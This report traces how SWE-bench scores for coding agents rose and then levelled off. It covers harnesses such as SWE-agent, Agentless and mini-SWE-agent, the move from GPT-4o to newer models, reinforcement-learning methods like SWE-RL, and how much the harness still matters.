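Designers could also have fitted their harnesses to the public issues, even if the model had memorized none of them. Yang and colleagues limited this risk by choosing SWE-agent's main settings on separate development issues. Xia and colleagues, however, compared several versions of Agentless on the same 300 Lite issues they used for its headline score.

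Picking the best of several versions favours one that got lucky. If five versions were equally good and their scores varied independently with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 1.2 points too high on average. That could create a small lead, but not Agentless's 13.7-point lead over SWE-agent. This calculation leaves out the many choices that designers don't report and any changes they make to a harness after reading failed runs on the test issues.

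The benchmark's data lists which existing tests should still pass after the fix, but its maintainers ask designers not to use that list. Xia and colleagues complied and had GPT-4o choose which tests Agentless should run. With the list, Agentless would have solved 98 issues, two more than its reported score.

Agentless had a similar lead on Verified and came first in OpenAI's own runs, so it is less likely to have been tuned narrowly to Lite's 300 issues. But all three sets come from the same 12 projects, so these results can't rule out that Agentless works better on those projects than on other software.

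## How soon did the gains level off, and what raised scores afterwards?

On Lite, the best score from a GPT-4 model in a harness with a published design rose from 18% in early April 2024 to 30.67% by the end of June, then only to 32.00% by late October. Later gains came mainly from newer models. By September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.00% on Verified in a harness that gives the model only a shell.

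### The best scores, month by month

| Month | Harness | Model | Score on Lite | Gain on the previous best (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Retrieval baseline | GPT-4 Turbo | 2.67% | – |
| April 2024 | SWE-agent | GPT-4 Turbo | 18.00% | 15.3 |
| April 2024 | AutoCodeRover | GPT-4 Turbo | 19.00% | 1.0 |
| May 2024 | Aider | GPT-4o | 25.0% | 6.0 |
| June 2024 | CodeR | GPT-4 Turbo | 28.33% | 3.3 |
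| June 2024 | AutoCodeRover, June version | GPT-4o | 30.67% | 2.3 |
| October 2024 | Agentless | GPT-4o | 32.00% | 1.3 |

The baseline's design dates from October 2023, but its GPT-4 Turbo score comes from a run in spring 2024. SWE-agent was announced in March 2024, and its leaderboard entry is dated 2 April. The largest single jump therefore came within six months of the benchmark's release. Scores rose another 12.7 points by the end of June, but only 1.3 points, or four issues, in the next four months.

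One workable definition of levelling off is that the best published score with one model version rises by less than three points in three months. On Lite, a rise that small is hard to tell from chance.

GPT-4 Turbo's scores never leveled off by this definition. Its best score rose by ten points between April and June, when CodeR set the last record with the model's November 2023 version. OpenAI had released GPT-4o in May, and most harness designers then switched to it, so the GPT-4 Turbo series ended while scores were still rising.

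GPT-4o's scores on Lite leveled off after June. Its best score with a published design stayed at 30.67% from the end of June to the end of September, and the October version of Agentless raised it by less than three points.

The date when gains leveled off is less certain on Verified. *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026) lists MASAI with GPT-4o at 32.6% in June and Agentless at 38.8% on 28 October, a rise of more than six points. But AutoCodeRover scored 38.40% with GPT-4o, and if that was its June version, the rise was only 0.4 points. It seems likely that it was the June version, because *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* reports that the Verified leaderboard lists older systems under their original Lite dates.

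### Did any later harness raise GPT-4o's score?

In October 2024, *SWE-Search* proposed Monte Carlo tree search for software agents. This method tries several possible next steps, estimates how promising each one is, and returns to an earlier point when a line of work goes badly. It could in principle help SWE-agent, which often kept making small edits to a failing approach.

However, no later result clearly passed Agentless's 38.8% on Verified. The best evidence is *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 134 Verified entries as they stood on 30 July 2026. GPT-4o appeared in six harnesses, whose highest and lowest scores differed by 78 issues. Agentless solved 194 issues with GPT-4o and SWE-agent solved 116, also a difference of 78. If both are among the six, none of the others can have solved more than 194.

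An unlabelled entry could still have done better with GPT-4o, since only 61 of the 134 entries name a single usable model.

Other late scores were lower. An agent from the engineering company EPAM scored 24.0% with GPT-4o in August 2024 and 27.0% in October. A newer version, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, reached 29.80% in one run listed on Princeton's SWE-bench Verified page. That run cost about $0.16 per issue, so it doesn't show what this version could have scored with 40 patches to choose from.

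By 2026, researchers were using GPT-4o mainly as a point of comparison. *ORACLE-SWE* (2026) gave models extra information about a bug, such as a test that reproduces it. The researchers included GPT-4o because they thought it was less likely than newer models to have memorized Verified. Its lower starting score also made the effect of each piece of information easier to see.

### Why did the scores stop rising?

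GPT-4o's own ability is the explanation with the best support, because other models scored much higher in the same harness. Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RL*, collected these Verified scores for Agentless:

| Model in Agentless | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.8% |
| o1-preview | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 49.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% |

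Different teams produced these scores, so their settings may not match exactly. Even so, replacing GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the number of solved issues by 60, while four months of work on GPT-4o harnesses had raised it by four on Lite. DeepSeek-R1 solved 36 more issues than DeepSeek-V3. The two models share a base, but DeepSeek trained R1 to reason at length before answering.

Augment Code, a company that makes coding assistants, reached a similar conclusion from experiments with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its *#1 open-source agent on SWE-Bench Verified by combining Claude 3.7 and O1* (2025) describes an agent that scored 65.4%. The engineers found that the score depended largely on the quality of the model and that better prompts soon stopped raising it. Running the agent several times and having OpenAI's o1 choose a patch added 3% to 8%.

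Several ideas that resembled the harnesses of 2024 brought no gain. The engineers tried semantic search, other editing tools, and a separate agent to work out how to run the project's tests. They also tried a final agent to repair anything the patch had broken, but it introduced as many faults into correct patches as it fixed.

GPT-4o had not quite reached its limit, though. MentatBot scored higher on Lite than Agentless did, and the 40 patches Agentless generated per issue included a correct one for 42% of the issues. Choosing better among those patches could therefore have added several points, but scoring far above 42% would have required GPT-4o to write correct patches for more issues.

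#### Were the remaining issues impossible?

Unsolvable issues explain little of the plateau. Liu and colleagues found that 468 of Verified's 500 issues were solved by at least one of the 134 entries and missed by at least one other. Other systems therefore solved at least 274 of the issues that Agentless missed with GPT-4o.

The ten highest entries together solved 449 issues, while the best single entry solved 396. Combining them adds fairly little because all ten solved the same 285 issues and failed on the same 51.

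Some of these passes may be wrong fixes, or fixes that a later model had memorized. OpenAI's audit of Verified implies that about 82 issues have serious flaws, yet Claude Opus 5 failed on only 15 of the 500, so it must have passed at least 67 of the flawed ones. Either many of those flaws don't prevent a model from passing, or the model had details that the issues didn't give. But even with all 82 removed, GPT-4o would have had more than 200 issues left to solve.

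#### Did developers move on too soon?

Developers had a strong reason to leave GPT-4o. In June 2024, SWE-agent solved 168 Verified issues with the new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 52 more than with GPT-4o. After MASAI that same month, no published harness change added as many solved issues to GPT-4o's Verified score. *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* found that Claude 3.5 was the most common model by July 2025.

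Work on harnesses continued to raise scores after developers switched from GPT-4o to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Liu and colleagues found nine harnesses that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and these solved between 168 and 317 issues. EPAM's three entries with this model solved 198, 277 and 314. Part of the range is probably due to the model, because Anthropic released an improved version under the same name in October 2024. Even so, the range makes it plausible that GPT-4o would have gained a few more points if developers had kept working with it.

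A harness that suits one model may not suit another, so it is hard to estimate how much GPT-4o would have gained. Agentless solved about 67 more issues than the average of EPAM's entries with GPT-4o, but 9 fewer with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. EPAM's later improvements might therefore have helped GPT-4o much less than they helped Claude.

#### Did companies keep better methods private?

Companies outscored the published designs in late summer 2024. On Verified, Honeycomb scored 40.6% on 20 August, Gru scored 45.2% four days later, and Solver scored 45.4% on 20 September. None of these entries lists the model it used. If any of them used only GPT-4o, the plateau was limited to published designs.

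Companies also supplied a growing share of the results. They submitted 41% of the Lite entries and 66% of the Verified entries that *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* covers. They didn't have to explain their methods, so some progress with GPT-4o may not be public. But private methods weren't necessary for higher scores, since a simple harness with a public design and a newer model soon beat all three companies.

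### Anthropic's two tools

Anthropic built that harness and described it in *Raising the bar on SWE-bench Verified with Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024). The updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 49% with it, compared with a previous best of 45%. The harness consists of a prompt and two tools, one for running shell commands and one for viewing, creating and editing files.

The prompt suggests exploring the code, reproducing the bug, editing the source and rerunning the reproduction script, in that order, but the harness doesn't enforce the order. The model decides what to do at each step and continues until it considers the job finished or fills its 200,000-token context window. One successful run took 12 steps, while some other runs took more than 100.

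Anthropic still put considerable effort into the tools. To edit a file, the model gives the existing text and its replacement, and the harness makes the change only if the existing text occurs exactly once. Otherwise the model receives an error message and can try again. The engineers also noticed that models got relative file paths wrong after changing directory, so they made the edit tool require full paths. The same kind of interface design raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in SWE-agent, whose framework Anthropic used as a starting point.

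The more elaborate harnesses had a much smaller advantage with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, Agentless solved 78 more issues than SWE-agent when both used GPT-4o. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it solved only 9 more than Anthropic's two-tool harness, which could be chance. OpenHands scored 53.0%, solving 20 more issues than Anthropic's harness.

One likely reason is that the model recovered better from mistakes. Anthropic reports that the updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet corrected itself more often than older models and tried several solutions instead of repeating an error. Xia and colleagues had argued for fixed steps partly because the agents of early 2024 recovered poorly from mistakes. Once a model could detect a failing approach, letting it choose its next action became less risky.

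### Old and new models with only a shell

The SWE-bench team compares models using mini-SWE-agent, a 100-line harness with no search command, file viewer or special editing tool. The model writes a shell command, the harness runs it and returns the output, and this repeats until the model submits its work. The team doesn't tune the harness to raise scores.

Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, uses mini-SWE-agent for most of the Verified scores on its SWE-bench leaderboard. The table also includes an earlier result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reported in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

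| Model in mini-SWE-agent | Released | Resolve rate on Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 52.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 69.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | February 2026 | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2026 | 88.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2026 | 97.0% |

Vals AI lists no score for GPT-4o. The closest comparison from the GPT-4 period is the plain shell agent that Yang and colleagues tested with GPT-4 Turbo, which solved 7.33% of Lite, or 11.00% with a demonstration. In SWE-agent, the same model scored about a quarter higher on Verified (22.4%) than on Lite (18.00%). If the same ratio held for the plain shell agent, GPT-4 Turbo would have scored roughly 9% to 14% on Verified.

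Models using a shell and a short loop thus went from resolving around a tenth of the issues to resolving nearly all of them. The newer models probably benefited from having seen more of the fixes in training, so the rise overstates how much better they became at repairing unfamiliar code. But the rise is far too large for a change in the harness to explain. Claude Opus 5 also cost $1.29 per issue, about half as much as SWE-agent with GPT-4 Turbo.

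The new models didn't need a special editor, either. Removing the edit command had lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score more than any other change to SWE-agent, but every model in mini-SWE-agent has to edit files with standard Linux commands. Cheaper models can also score well, as GPT-5.6 Luna did with 93.0% at about $0.04 per issue.

Vals AI has stopped testing new models on Verified because scores are close to the maximum. On the harder SWE-Bench Pro V2, a set of 642 tasks that its developers repaired and published in 2026, Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% and GPT-6 Astra solves 96.9%, each in its maker's own harness.

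### Training the model to do the harness's work

The 2024 harnesses compensated for tasks GPT-4 did unreliably, such as finding the faulty lines, writing a valid patch and checking the result. Developers later trained models to do these tasks themselves. SWE-RL, by Wei and colleagues, was one of the first open examples, and trained Meta's Llama 3.3 on the patch-writing step of Agentless.

The model was trained on GitHub pull requests that fixed a reported bug. These were selected from a collection of about 11 million, which excluded every project that SWE-bench uses. The model received the issue, the full contents of the files that the developers had changed, and some related files that they had not. Earlier models trained without the unchanged files had learned to edit every file in the prompt.

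The model reasoned about the problem and then wrote its edits in Agentless's format, with the old code followed by the new. An answer in the wrong format scored −1. Otherwise, a program scored the patch from 0 to 1 by its similarity to the developers' patch. The score was 2*M*/*T*, where *M* is the number of matching characters and *T* is the total number of characters in both patches. If a 600-character patch shares 350 characters with the developers' 400-character patch, its score is 700/1,000, or 0.7.

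The model wrote 16 answers for each issue. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its own attempts. Training made answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. The scoring required no tests or working installation of the project, but it could give a low score to a correct fix written in an unusual way.

Wei and colleagues measured the effect on patch writing alone by giving each model the right files from Verified and not using tests to choose a patch.

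| Model and method | Correct format | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, one attempt | 12.2% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3, vote among 20 attempts | 44.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama trained on worked examples, one attempt | 96.2% | 29.6% |
| Llama trained with SWE-RL, one attempt | 95.6% | 34.8% |

Voting among 20 attempts helps a harness cope with bad formatting, since it can discard malformed answers before counting the votes. Voting roughly tripled the score, while training raised it more than sixfold with a single attempt. Most of the gain from training probably came from learning the format, because a model trained on worked examples improved nearly as much. SWE-RL added another five points even though its formatting was slightly worse, so it also seems to have improved the repairs themselves.

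The training also let the researchers simplify the harness into Agentless Mini, which drops the steps that narrow the search within a file. The model instead receives whole files and has to find the faulty code as it reasons. Giving GPT-4o whole files had made it less accurate. The trained model could also choose files and write reproduction tests, although its training covered only writing patches.

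The trained model's score still depended heavily on its harness, Agentless Mini. The model solved 41.0% of Verified, slightly more than GPT-4o in Agentless, but the harness generated 500 patches per issue and used 30 generated tests to choose among them. With 20 patches the score was 33.6%, and with 160 it was 40.0%. Wei and colleagues point out that a fixed pipeline prevents the model from learning from the results of its own actions. They planned to train it next as an agent that could search and run code.

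*SWE-MILE* (Cui, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a later method of this kind. Its agent works in a real repository with tools for searching, reading, editing, running commands and submitting. The method rewards progress along the way as well as the finished patch, so a useful search can count even when the run fails. A simple form of reinforcement learning would score only the finished patch.

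The agent gets a small reward when a relevant file first appears in its search results and a larger one when it reads the file. After each change to the code, a second copy of the repository runs the tests. The method then calculates

*p* − 0.1 (if anything broke) − 0.5*b*

where *p* is the share of the required tests that the agent has fixed and *b* is the share of previously passing tests that it has broken. Suppose an edit fixes two of four required tests but breaks one of 100 others. The value rises from 0 to 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.005, or 0.395. If the next edit repairs the broken test, it rises to 0.5. The reward for each action depends on the change in this value, so breaking something and repairing it brings no overall profit.

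Agentless and MASAI used fixed stages to find the right files and check for broken tests. With this training method, the model practises both tasks until it does them without being told. Cui and colleagues report substantial improvements on two kinds of long programming task. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI publish much less about how they train their models, so it isn't clear how much of their progress on SWE-bench came from similar methods.

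### How much does the harness still matter?

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) provides the best recent measurement, from running three models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks. The harnesses were mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Pi and OpenCode add special tools for reading, searching and editing.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
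| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, the choice of harness made almost no difference in percentage points. Inkling, the weakest of the three, did noticeably worse in Pi. The gap was wider on the 51 hardest tasks, where Inkling solved 21 in Pi and 32 in OpenCode. The harness explained only 0.3% of the variation in whether an attempt succeeded, while the model explained 2.7% and the task 32%.

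These gaps look small partly because the scores have little room to rise. In log-odds, Inkling gained 0.72 from Pi to OpenCode, about as much as GPT-4o gained from SWE-agent to Agentless (0.74). Kimi K3 gained 0.57 as its failures fell from about 26 tasks to 15, but that estimate is very uncertain because there were so few failures. A better harness can therefore still remove a fair share of a strong model's failures.

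The harness had a clearer effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent, but GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million in all three harnesses.

Harnesses made by the model's own developer don't reliably do better either. *SWE-Serve* (2026) reports a test on 53 tasks involving software that runs AI models. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 both solved 75.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% in OpenAI's Codex and Claude Opus 5 solved 69.8% in Anthropic's Claude Code. The larger gap is only about three tasks.

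Vals AI lists Claude Opus 4.8 on Verified at 88.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 85.8% in Claude Code, and GPT-5.5 at 82.6% in mini-SWE-agent and 76.4% in Codex. However, the runs in the companies' own harnesses cost less than half as much per issue, so they may have scored lower because the models did less work.

Older models gained more from a fuller harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 52.8% in mini-SWE-agent and 63.7% in Anthropic's own harness, a gap of about 11 points. For Gemini 3 Pro, released nine months later, the gap was two points. Two tests of Gemini 3 Pro in mini-SWE-agent differed by at least that much, at 74.2% and 76.4%.

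A poor match between harness and task can still greatly lower a strong model's score. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) compares SWE-agent with a general-purpose agent on 50 Verified issues. GPT-5 solved 46% in SWE-agent but only 12% in the general-purpose agent, and GPT-4.1 solved 44% and 2%. In *SWE-Test* (2026), where models search for security flaws by predicting which inputs will trigger them, Kimi K2.6 scored 3.7% in a neutral harness and 16.7% in its developer's harness, though it made more tool calls in the neutral one.
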